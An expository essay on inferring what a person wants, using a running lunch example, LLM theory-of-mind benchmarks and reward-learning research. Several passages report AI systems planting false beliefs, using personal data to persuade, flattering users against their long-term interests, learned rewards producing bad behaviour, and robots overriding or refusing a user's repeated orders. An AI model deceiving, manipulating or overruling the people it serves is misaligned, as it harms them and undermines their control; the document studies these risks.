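Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to all of Mira's behaviour, including what she would do if the bakery changed, how she would answer a question and how she would rate a lunch. Inferring her values from any of this evidence therefore still requires a normative assumption, though sometimes only a modest one.

Changing the environment doesn't distinguish the perverse Mira from the competent one. Fixing one reward at 0 doesn't either, since 0 stays 0 when its sign changes. Inferring what someone wants from their other wants also fails, since a perverse Miriam could want flu but get vaccinated because she pursues her aims badly. Teaching requires the teacher and learner to share a convention, and the competent and perverse Miras are like two people who use the red and blue buttons in opposite ways.

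Adding a known charge to one option is more useful. Suppose Mira chooses pastry 80 per cent of the time when both lunches cost the same, and 60 per cent of the time when the pastry costs a euro more. If we assume that she would rather keep her money, she can't be perverse, because a perverse Mira would choose pastry more often when it cost more. The extra euro lowers the log odds of her choosing pastry from ln 4 = 1.39 to ln 1.5 = 0.41. If each euro lowers them by the same 0.98, her preference for pastry is worth 1.39 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.41 euros. The assistant doesn't need to know β, as long as it is the same at both prices.

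A belief model can help with another part of the planner if the assistant measures Mira's beliefs separately, for instance by asking how fresh she thinks the salad is. Asking what she wants is useful if she answers sincerely and understands her own wants well enough. The assistant can also learn this way that what present-biased Mira chooses at noon conflicts with what she would order the evening before, but her answers can't show which choice it should act on.

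## Using a language model to interpret people

Every method so far needs assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. The designers of most current assistants rely on a language model for these assumptions instead of writing them down. The model has learned from a vast amount of human writing how people usually explain one another's behaviour. If a user writes that Mira walked past the bakery and bought a salad, the model may suggest that she is watching her diet or hasn't heard about the bakery's new menu, but it is very unlikely to suggest that she hates every lunch she eats.

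*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) describes how an assistant could benefit from guessing what a user wants. A user who asks for help with a tax return may want an adviser, a completed form or a lesson about taxes, and a model that infers which one the user wants can help without needing an explanation. But wrong guesses can do harm once an assistant can act on them. If a user complains about his boss, the assistant might infer that he wants to resign and send a resignation letter on his behalf.

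### The early dispute

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests. In the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), he used 40 tasks and counted a task as solved only if the model answered all eight versions of the story correctly, including some in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do.

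Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to the stories made a model fail. In one story, a bag of popcorn was labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the character would believe it held chocolate, although she could see the popcorn. This suggested that the model was completing a familiar story. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that the models in this early work responded to what characters believed, but less well than people did, and that small alterations could make them fail.

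James Strachan and colleagues widened the comparison in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), which included 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat them at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did worse at noticing when someone had accidentally said something tactless. The cause seems to have been caution, because GPT-4 didn't give a definite answer on whether the speaker knew the remark would hurt, but chose correctly when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know.

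### Harder tests of current models

Researchers have since tried to make the tests harder by asking about beliefs about beliefs, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" But if all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where the cake is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures a question's real difficulty by the number of different events needed to settle the successive beliefs in it. By this measure, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions in an earlier benchmark, Hi-ToM, were truly fourth-order.

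The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that do require every level and had four models answer them directly:

| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

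People also found the questions hard, scoring 33.3 per cent overall and about 9 per cent on the fourth and fifth orders combined, though they saw only three stories and couldn't reread them. The second-order scores matter more for an assistant, which will rarely need four levels. Two are enough for questions such as what the baker thinks Mira believes about his menu.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaced the questions with a game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and win if they choose the same word without communicating. For a baker and a gardener, the words might be "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "herbs". If only the baker knows, both should choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows, both are expected to choose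 "time". Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two cases. In the third, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. The expected choice in that case is debatable, since a baker who sees "spade" might guess that the partner is a gardener. But most failures were simpler mistakes, in which at least one player chose a word that fitted its own profession.

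This is the egocentric error that simulation theory predicts in people. Vision-language models, which also process images, make it in the Director Task, where a player moves objects on shelves for a director who can't see all of them. If the director asks for the small candle, the player should ignore a smaller one that only the player can see. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, found that nine leading models made the egocentric error on 78 per cent of trials when they answered without reasoning first, a rate closer to children's than to adults'. When they reasoned first, several came close to the right answers.

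A language model can pass such tests without machinery dedicated to minds. As described earlier, one model links characters to states by their order of mention. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found that models also use general components that detect when any representation, whether a belief or an out-of-date photograph, differs from the current state of the world.

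### Using a belief to predict and to act

An assistant has to work out both what a person believes and what they will do as a result. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested these abilities separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

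| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

A model scores far below 50 per cent, which guessing can't explain, by judging Mary as if she had the information the model was given, even though it has just answered that she doesn't.

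Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about Mary's knowledge raised its score from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on her behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on whether that behaviour was reasonable. With the same kind of reminder, GPT-4o reached only 42.2 per cent on reasonableness. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a similar effect in small open models. A reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on behaviour from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent. Showing the model examples with answers instead raised it to 66.0 per cent, but lowered accuracy on reasonableness from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. Much of the failure therefore comes from not using information the model already has, though a reminder also reveals which information matters. Neither study includes the newest models, so the gap between having information and using it may have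 narrowed.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can act on beliefs by having them work together in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, and can enter only some rooms and send only a few messages. The researchers kept only tasks that the agents could complete when everyone knew everything, so that failures would come from mishandling what others did and didn't know. Afterwards they asked each agent what its partners knew.

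| Model | Standard tasks completed | Partners' knowledge reported | Hard tasks completed | Partners' knowledge reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

No model completed any hard task on all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably use it. The results on the hard tasks support this, but a program wrote those tasks using examples that were mostly ones models had already failed. On the standard tasks, which relied slightly less on such examples, both Gemini models completed more tasks than they could report on correctly. The size and direction of the gap between reporting and completion depend on how researchers choose the tasks.

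Higher test scores may not help users either. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied techniques that improve theory-of-mind benchmark scores to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. With simulated users, none of the techniques reliably improved the models' help with maths, coding or editing. In counselling conversations, GPT-4o improved on every measure, but fine-tuning lowered Llama's scores for safety and ethics. When 100 people compared versions of the models in conversation, the differences were often too subtle to notice.

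### Learning what one person prefers

Most of these tests have characters with ordinary wants, so a model can do well by knowing what anyone would do, but an assistant needs to know what Mira in particular prefers. In *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 42 people kept records of their meals, work, shopping and leisure for four to six weeks and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers added about as many invented events, which hinted at the answers through behaviour, and then asked 54 models to predict the answers.

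With four options per question, guessing would score 25 per cent. The models averaged 34.8 per cent with no information about the person and 47.2 per cent with the full record. Almost half of their advantage over guessing therefore came from general patterns in what people prefer. The best model reached 55.0 per cent from the record alone. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2 per cent when it was also given a personal profile and a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers. These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because removing the invented events lowered the scores of four representative models by 2 to 11 points when they had only the record. However, a perfect score may be impossible, because people may not answer a survey the same way twice.

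A model can also be right for the wrong reason. In another part of the study, ten mostly smaller models had to predict when participants would want help, and why. Participants wanted help at 111 moments, and no model gave a matching reason for more than 40 per cent of them.

Preferences also change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated 360 users who talked to an assistant for six months. A user might enjoy Socratic discussion, become a chief executive, and from then on prefer direct advice without ever saying so. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, picked the right reply from five options 52.8 per cent of the time. Scores are low partly because the benchmark excludes every question that any of five models could answer without the conversation history. When a preference had changed, all 25 models chose the outdated one more often than they would have if their errors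 were spread evenly across the four wrong options, though the average was only 29.2 per cent of errors, against an expected 25 per cent.

Memory was only part of the problem. Even when given just the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0 per cent on a sample of preferences that had changed. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points respectively.

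However, an assistant should not revise its view of Mira every time something happens to her. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate related preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5 per cent of the events led to large changes in several preferences, so an assistant that assumed such a change every time would usually be wrong.

Language models also estimate users' traits without being asked to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could read a chatbot's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its activations during a conversation. The chatbot was based on Llama 2. When they altered the activations to change an estimate, the chatbot's answers changed too, so it was using these estimates.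 If an assistant suggests a lunch because of Mira's apparent age, it is guessing from training text about people of that age, and she may never learn the reason for the suggestion.

### Letting Bayes' rule weigh the guesses

The inverse-planning model of the student and the food trucks weighed beliefs and wants against each other, but researchers had to list the possibilities by hand. A language model can supply the list. In *AutoToM* (2025), Zhining Zhang, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues combine the two methods as follows:

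1. The language model reads a scene and proposes which mental states matter, such as a belief about where something is or a goal.
2. It suggests possible values for each, and estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each combination.
3. A separate program applies Bayes' rule to these estimates.
4. If the answer is still too uncertain, the method adds further mental states or earlier moments in the story and tries again.

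Across five benchmarks, this raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from about 63 to 81 per cent.

Suppose Mira looks through the bakery window and then walks to the salad bar. A language model might supply the first three columns of this table, and Bayes' rule the last:

| Explanation | Plausibility beforehand | Chance of what she did | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted a change | 50% | 10% | 25% |
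| She wanted a salad and thinks the bakery has none | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| She wanted a pastry and saw that they had sold out | 20% | 60% | 60% |

The explanation that was least probable at the start becomes the most probable, because it is the only one that accounts for the look through the window. A model that answered straight away might have given the most typical explanation instead. But the calculation can't correct bad estimates or add missing explanations. If Mira had quarrelled with the baker and looked in to see whether he was there, the three probabilities would still add up to 100 per cent, even though none of the three explanations would be correct.

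A similar division of labour works for nested beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* introduces HOPTRACE, in which a language model turns a story into a list of who saw or heard what, and who knew that they had. An ordinary program then looks up the answer. On the written stories, HOPTRACE averaged 76.6 per cent across the four models, against about 55 per cent for the best alternative methods. GPT-6 Sol's score on fifth-order questions rose from 44 per cent with step-by-step reasoning to 90 per cent with HOPTRACE. The program has an advantage on this benchmark because it follows the same rules that define the correct answers. On Hi-ToM, GPT-6 Sol's score rose only from 80.3 to 82.4 per cent.

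*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a way to infer preferences that combines a language model with a statistical model. The language model generates dimensions on which people's tastes might differ, for instance in films, and the statistical model estimates from a person's choices how much each dimension matters to them. The system then puts its main conclusions into words, and the person confirms or removes each one. For Mira, it might conclude that she likes quick lunches. If she actually goes to the bakery because of the baker, she can remove that conclusion even though it fits all her choices.

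### Whose idea of a mistake?

None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If two accounts of Mira predict the same lunches, observing her lunches can't change the odds between them. But a language model supplies the starting odds. Almost nobody writes about people who hate pastries and eat them because they always choose badly, so the model gives that account of Mira a tiny starting probability, and her lunches don't raise it. This is a very useful assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said people must share, and the model learned it from what people write.

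The assumption is less secure when people disagree. Suppose Mira says she is on a diet but keeps buying pastries. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have decided that the pleasure is worth it and only claim to be dieting. If both explanations predict the same purchases, and the model starts by assigning a 95 per cent probability to the first, it will still assign 95 per cent after observing ten thousand purchases.

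What Mira says can change the model's estimate, but only slowly if people often make excuses. Suppose someone who really thinks the pleasure is worth it would say so 90 per cent of the time, and someone who is giving in would say it 30 per cent of the time to save face. When Mira says it, the odds that she is giving in fall from 19 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is still a probability of 86 per cent. Even if each statement counts as fresh evidence, she has to say it three times before the model rates it more likely than not that she means it. This scepticism helps an ordinary dieter, but it also leads the assistant to doubt an unusual one who means what she says.

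The starting odds come partly from the people who wrote the model's training text. Those who write more have more influence, and people tend to write about behaviour that seems to need explaining. Companies then adjust the model using their own rules about good answers and the judgements of hired raters. Street notes that this training generalises feedback from thousands of people, and hopes that inferring each user's goals in conversation could partly counteract its homogenising effect. The training text also includes arguments on both sides of most questions about how to live. A model can therefore describe how a dietitian and a gourmet would each see Mira's lunches, but somebody still has to decide which of them the assistant should follow.

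Pooled judgements can describe individuals badly even where no deep question of values arises. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared individual users' rankings of language models with a ranking based on everyone's pooled preferences. By one statistical method, the correlation averaged only 0.04 and was near zero or negative for 57 per cent of users. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, since each person supplies few comparisons and another method gave an average of 0.43. Even so, the pooled ranking was a poor guide to what many users liked.

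A model can also misread choices that almost anyone would find easy to understand. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), GPT-4o was told that people had chosen 28 units of an invented currency, Tenits, over 26 units of another, Tanas. Every time, it concluded that they preferred Tenits as a currency, although the larger amount was enough to explain the choice. Its answer followed a common way of talking about people ("she chose it, so she likes it") instead of this simpler explanation.

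Text may also convey only part of how humans read minds. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI, point out that trust, reputation and the fear of being excluded shape how people interpret one another. They question whether a machine can have the benefits of this ability without similar pressures. They also observe that cognitive scientists treat a bias as a clue to how the mind works, whereas engineers treat it as an error to remove. An assistant for Mira needs to treat her biases as clues to predict her, but it also needs to treat some of them as errors to advise her, and the text it learned from doesn't mark where to switch from one to the other.

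### Understanding a person without serving her

A language model that represents Mira's wants correctly may still fail to serve them, either through incompetence, as in the simulated house, or because it is pursuing something else. If it is pursuing something else, representing her more accurately makes things worse.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could plant beliefs in others without talking to them. The model controls a simulated building and has to make Olivia believe, for example, that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it isn't. It can move objects and send people from room to room to control what each person sees. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its performance varied more across settings than theirs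 did.

All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for alignment, but it seems a weak one. People showed the same pattern, and creating a false belief takes more planning because the model has to hide something. The models may therefore be worse at deceiving rather than reluctant to do it, in which case the difference will shrink as they improve.

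Information about a person also helps a language model persuade them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot formed internal estimates of some of these attributes from the conversation alone.

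This can go wrong even if nobody intends manipulation. Street warns that a model trained to produce replies people like may use its understanding of them to please them now, against what they want in the long run. Her example is a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for the community but enjoys answers that confirm an existing bias. Similarly, an assistant that knows Mira can't resist warm bread at noon could offer the evening before to order her salad, but if it has learned to seek her approval at lunchtime, it will suggest the bakery just before noon.

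## Checking the result and acting on it

Suppose the assistant has combined all its evidence into an account of what Mira wants. The usual check in machine learning is to fit the account to some of her lunches and see how well it predicts the rest. This catches some errors, such as reading too much into ten days, but it can't show that the account is right about what she wants. The account in which Mira is competent, the one in which she is perverse, and the one whose reward function is made from the logarithms of her choice probabilities all predict the remaining lunches equally well.

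### Four stronger tests

A researcher can first test the method on simulated people whose rewards the researcher chose, as Chan and colleagues did with their biased planners. A method that fails to recover a known reward from someone with one simple bias is unlikely to work on Mira. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because simulated people have only the biases the researcher included. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that real human data differ noticeably from data generated by the standard models.

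A second test is to change the person's situation and predict what she will do. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, from 2006 and 2026, in which researchers ran field experiments, fitted a model to the control group alone, and accurately predicted how the treatment would change people's behaviour. But a correct prediction supports an account only if rival accounts predict something else, and only for similar changes. The perverse Mira also passes this test, unless the change is to something like a price, where the observer already knows which direction is worse for her.

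The observer can also repeat the inference with several assumed planners. In the earlier example, the inference favoured the bakery when the planner had no present bias, and the salad bar when the planner gave later drawbacks half weight. This disagreement shows that the assistant's advice depends on a bias it hasn't measured. Agreement is less informative, because planners can share a mistake. If every planner assumes that Mira knows the bakery sells salads, all the inferences may wrongly indicate that she prefers the salad bar.

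Finally, the assistant can put its conclusions into words for Mira to confirm or reject. She can judge a sentence like "you prefer quick lunches" far more easily than a reward function with millions of parameters. But she may agree out of politeness or misunderstand her own motives, and her answer at noon may differ from her answer the evening before.

### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

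A reward function can rank nearly every test case correctly and still cause terrible behaviour when a machine maximises it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with three simulated robots. They knew the true reward for each task and used it to label the better movement in each of about 52,000 pairs. They trained a network to predict these labels, then trained a robot to maximise the reward the network had learned.

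| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the robots' bad behaviour higher scores than the behaviour of robots trained on the true reward, so the robots had not simply failed to learn. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the patient's mouth from the front. A rule that favoured moving the spoon further back therefore ranked them about as well as one that favoured getting closer to the mouth. When the robot maximised the learned reward, it moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

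A machine that maximises a learned reward can end up in situations unlike those in the training data, where the reward's errors have not been corrected. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem in language models and reduces it by repeatedly retraining the reward model, with more weight on answers like those the language model currently gives.

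Choosing the highest score also favours overestimates. Suppose 1,000 dishes are all worth 0 to Mira, and the assistant's estimates have normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The dish with the highest estimate will typically appear to be worth about 3.2.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that the reasons behind a reward can reveal problems that accuracy scores don't show. They studied reward models, programs that judge which of two answers people would prefer and that developers use to train language models. Two reward models scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three standard tests. Lai and colleagues used each to train a copy of the same language model. The reward rose steadily both times, but one copy improved while the other's performance collapsed.

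Both reward models gave reasons for their verdicts. In an illustrative case, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a reward model correctly picks the more sympathetic reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. The reward model behind the collapse gave unsound reasons for 37 to 62 per cent of its correct verdicts, depending on the test, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for the other. Comparing only two reward models can't establish that unsound reasons caused the collapse. But when Lai and colleagues trained reward models to give sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, the language models trained with those reward models also did better.

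Accuracy is still useful if the test resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared 17 reward models. Accuracy on one benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in how well the trained language models performed, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60 per cent. The type of error matters too, because some ranking mistakes do no harm in training, or even help (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026). Scores that account for this usually predict the trained model's performance better, though sometimes still poorly.

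These are some common signs that an inferred account is wrong:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Something trivial has a huge reward, like the gated road in Nottingham | The reward is compensating for a mistake about the person's options or beliefs |
| Predictions fail when conditions change | A potential added to the true reward, or a wrong discount factor |
| Different planners imply opposite wants | A bias that some of the planners leave out |
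| The verdict is right but the reason is wrong | A feature that happened to accompany what the person cared about |
| The learned reward rises while the person's own ratings fall | Maximisation has moved beyond the training data |
| No candidate reward explains a request | A missing feature |
| The person's answers depend on the wording or the time of day | A bias, or a preference that she forms only when asked |

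### Questions with the same answer for every candidate

An assistant may not need to know which reward function is right. If every reward function that fits the data implies the same answer to a question about new conditions, the assistant can safely use that answer as long as the planner is right. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out for which questions the answers all agree.

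The two women at the bakery illustrate the results. The first dislikes queueing but loves pastries, while the second enjoys queueing and hates leaving without a pastry. At present, both join the queue 73 per cent of the time.

| Change | How often the first joins | How often the second joins |
|---|---|---|
| A discount adds 1 to the reward for buying | 81% | 81% |
| A better recipe doubles the reward for buying | 92% | 73% |
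| The baker turns away half the people who join | 59% | 79% |

Adding a known amount to a reward affects both women equally, but doubling a reward doesn't, because buying is worth 3 to the first woman and 0 to the second. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that removing an option also has a predictable effect on behaviour, provided it doesn't change how the remaining options lead from one situation to the next. But we generally can't predict what someone would do if they had another person's wants. Even when we can predict someone's behaviour, we may not be able to predict the effect on their welfare.

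Their model of firms entering and leaving a market shows how an arbitrary assumption can mislead. Suppose a researcher assumes that firms get nothing for their equipment when they leave. Entering then looks less attractive than it is, so the estimated cost of entry has to be very low or even negative to explain why firms enter. If the estimate is −10, a subsidy that cuts the cost by a tenth raises it to −9, and the model predicts that the subsidy will discourage entry.

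They found a similar problem in real data on American farmland. They compared a model that used standard assumptions about the cost of changing land use with one that also used land prices. The two models agreed on how farmers would respond to a lasting change in crop returns, but predicted changes in opposite directions when the researchers simulated a higher cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax. The researchers also used the land prices to test the standard assumptions, and the assumptions failed the test.

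For comparisons between habits under unchanged conditions, van der Laan and colleagues show how to calculate confidence intervals as well as estimates. When the candidates give different answers, an observer can still calculate a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues do this for firms' decisions to export in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Suppose we set the reward for walking past the bakery to 0, and assume that Mira's rewards for queueing and for leaving empty-handed are no higher. These assumptions imply that, with the better recipe, she would join the queue between 88 and 92 per cent of the time. The range is only as reliable as the assumption about queueing, which rules out the second woman because she enjoys it.

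### Averaging, caution and asking

An assistant that must act before it knows which candidate is right can average over them. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that Mira simply likes pastries, and there is a 10 per cent chance that bread makes her ill. It can order one of three lunches, or ask her first, with a penalty of 0.2 for interrupting her.

| Action | Value if she likes pastries (90%) | Value if bread makes her ill (10%) | Average value | Largest regret |
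|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a pastry | 2 | −6 | 1.2 | 7 |
| Order a salad | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Order soup | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ask, then order | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

If the assistant can't ask, the pastry is the better choice on average. A more cautious rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss from not knowing the truth, which is the soup. Asking is best by either standard here, provided Mira knows the answer and gives it truthfully.

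Averaging requires every candidate to use the same scale, since a candidate with inflated numbers would otherwise dominate. Caution doesn't need probabilities, but it can give too much influence to a far-fetched candidate. If the assistant can't rule out that Mira hates everything she normally eats, minimax regret may lead it to ignore most of what it has learned.

Caution does have an advantage when a machine's training is imperfect. Suppose a flawed goal leads to the wrong action in one situation in a thousand, losing 1 unit of value each time. This lowers the average by only 0.001, which training may not correct, but the largest regret is 1. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that, in the environments where a machine trains, a policy can pursue the wrong goal while almost maximising average value, but not while almost minimising the largest regret.

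### When to obey

Mira may also give orders, and an obedient assistant carries out the mistaken ones along with the sensible ones. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step, uses the orders to learn what the human wants, and then decides whether to comply. They assume that outcomes have known features, that only the human knows how much each feature matters, and that no choice affects later ones.

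If the robot's model of the human is correct, its best policy is to average over the candidate rewards and take the action with the highest average value. Milli and colleagues prove that this policy is never worse on average than obeying, and that a robot following it will always obey only if the human never makes mistakes. A robot that learns the true reward eventually obeys only the best orders. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

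These results depend on the model being correct. Overriding Mira's salad orders, like setting up a standing order at the bakery, helps her if the salads are mistakes, but makes her lunches worse if she has reasons for choosing them that nobody recorded.

Unrecorded reasons are features missing from the assistant's model. Suppose the assistant considers only price and calories, and Mira can choose a salad (4 euros, 300 calories), a pastry (6 euros, 500 calories) or a pie (8 euros, 700 calories). She orders the pastry because the baker makes it himself. No weights on price and calories can make the pastry the best choice, because any weights that make it better than the salad make the pie better still. The assistant will therefore refuse her order however often she repeats it.

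In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what Mira cares about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

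Milli and colleagues also considered a simpler robot that acts on the single reward function that makes the orders so far most probable. If it misjudges how reliably the human chooses, this changes only the scale of the weights, so its actions stay the same. The averaging robot lacks this protection. The simpler robot also follows any first order that some reward function could make the best choice, which provides a way to detect missing features:

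1. Obey the first ten orders, whatever they are.
2. For each one, work out what the robot would have done if it had been the only order so far.
3. If the robot would often have disobeyed, features are probably missing, so keep obeying. Otherwise, start acting on the inferred reward.

In the simulations, this robot did better than the basic version when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right for ordering lunch, but their simulated human makes only random errors. If Mira is present-biased, obeying her at noon means ordering a pastry she would have rejected the evening before.

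### What a person would want with true beliefs

Even a perfect account of what someone wants can leave open what a system should do about it. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a smoker wants to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless. Suppose the pleasure is worth 1 to him and the true harm would count as −5 by his own standards. He thinks the harm is 0, so he values smoking at 1, but with true beliefs he would value it at −4. The system cannot learn from further observation which of these two values it should act on.

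The argument for informed wants is that the man also wants to be healthy, and his mistake stops him from getting what he wants. Similarly, if Mira walks to the salad bar only because she doesn't know the bakery sells salads, ordering her one from the bakery hardly seems to override her wishes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour models that link people's preferences to how they would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed".

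The argument for serving people's actual wants is that the system may be mistaken and that people want to make their own decisions. A system that served only informed wants could reject almost any request by claiming to know better.

The system can often just tell the person the facts. If the man then stops smoking, his actual and informed wants agree, and if he continues, his want no longer depends on the mistake. It is harder to know what to do when he doesn't believe the system or there is no time to tell him. It can also be unclear what counts as informing someone. A gruesome film about lung disease might put the man off cigarettes without teaching him anything new, and someone has to decide whether his reaction reveals what he really wants. The case for acting on an informed want seems strongest when the mistake is about a plain fact, the harm is serious and the system can't ask.

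### Is there a utility function to find?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether people have a stable utility function. One problem is that some preferences may be incomplete. The paper describes a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If they were equally good, adding a hundred euros to one should settle the choice, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people.

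Reward functions are also limited because they score each step separately and the scores are then added up. If Mira promised the baker on Monday that she would visit on Friday, the value of Friday's visit depends on Monday's promise. A reward function can account for this only if each state records every promise that still matters. A utility function over whole histories could account for it without such records, but unless it is restricted further, a function of this kind could also fit any behaviour.

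Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons. They propose that people evaluate the options by separate standards, weigh those standards against one another where possible, and then decide. Mira may judge her lunches by health, pleasure and kindness to the baker, but weigh the three differently from day to day. If so, there may be no fixed weights for the assistant to find, although her judgements on each standard could be quite stable.

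A defender of utility functions can reply that the state can include whatever changes Mira's weights, such as her mood or who she is with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions can be useful approximations, largely because they are compact. An assistant also has to order something even when Mira has no preference, but it doesn't have to act as if she has one. One alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest is to give each option a range of values. If a pastry is worth between 2 and 5 to Mira, a salad between 3 and 4, and soup between 0 and 1, the assistant can rule out the soup and let her choose between the other two.

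Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on these standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that current training methods use preferences collected at one time, while users continue to change. The proposal's main weakness is that people may disagree about the standards too. A good assistant would also still have to infer what people want, such as what Mira would like for lunch.

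Standards are most useful where an assistant can influence the preferences it is supposed to serve. If Mira forms a preference only when asked, she may choose a salad when asked about health and a pastry when asked about pleasure. An assistant trained to satisfy her could learn to ask whichever question produces the easiest preference to satisfy. Her preferences alone may not count against this, because once she has formed them, she may be perfectly happy with the result.
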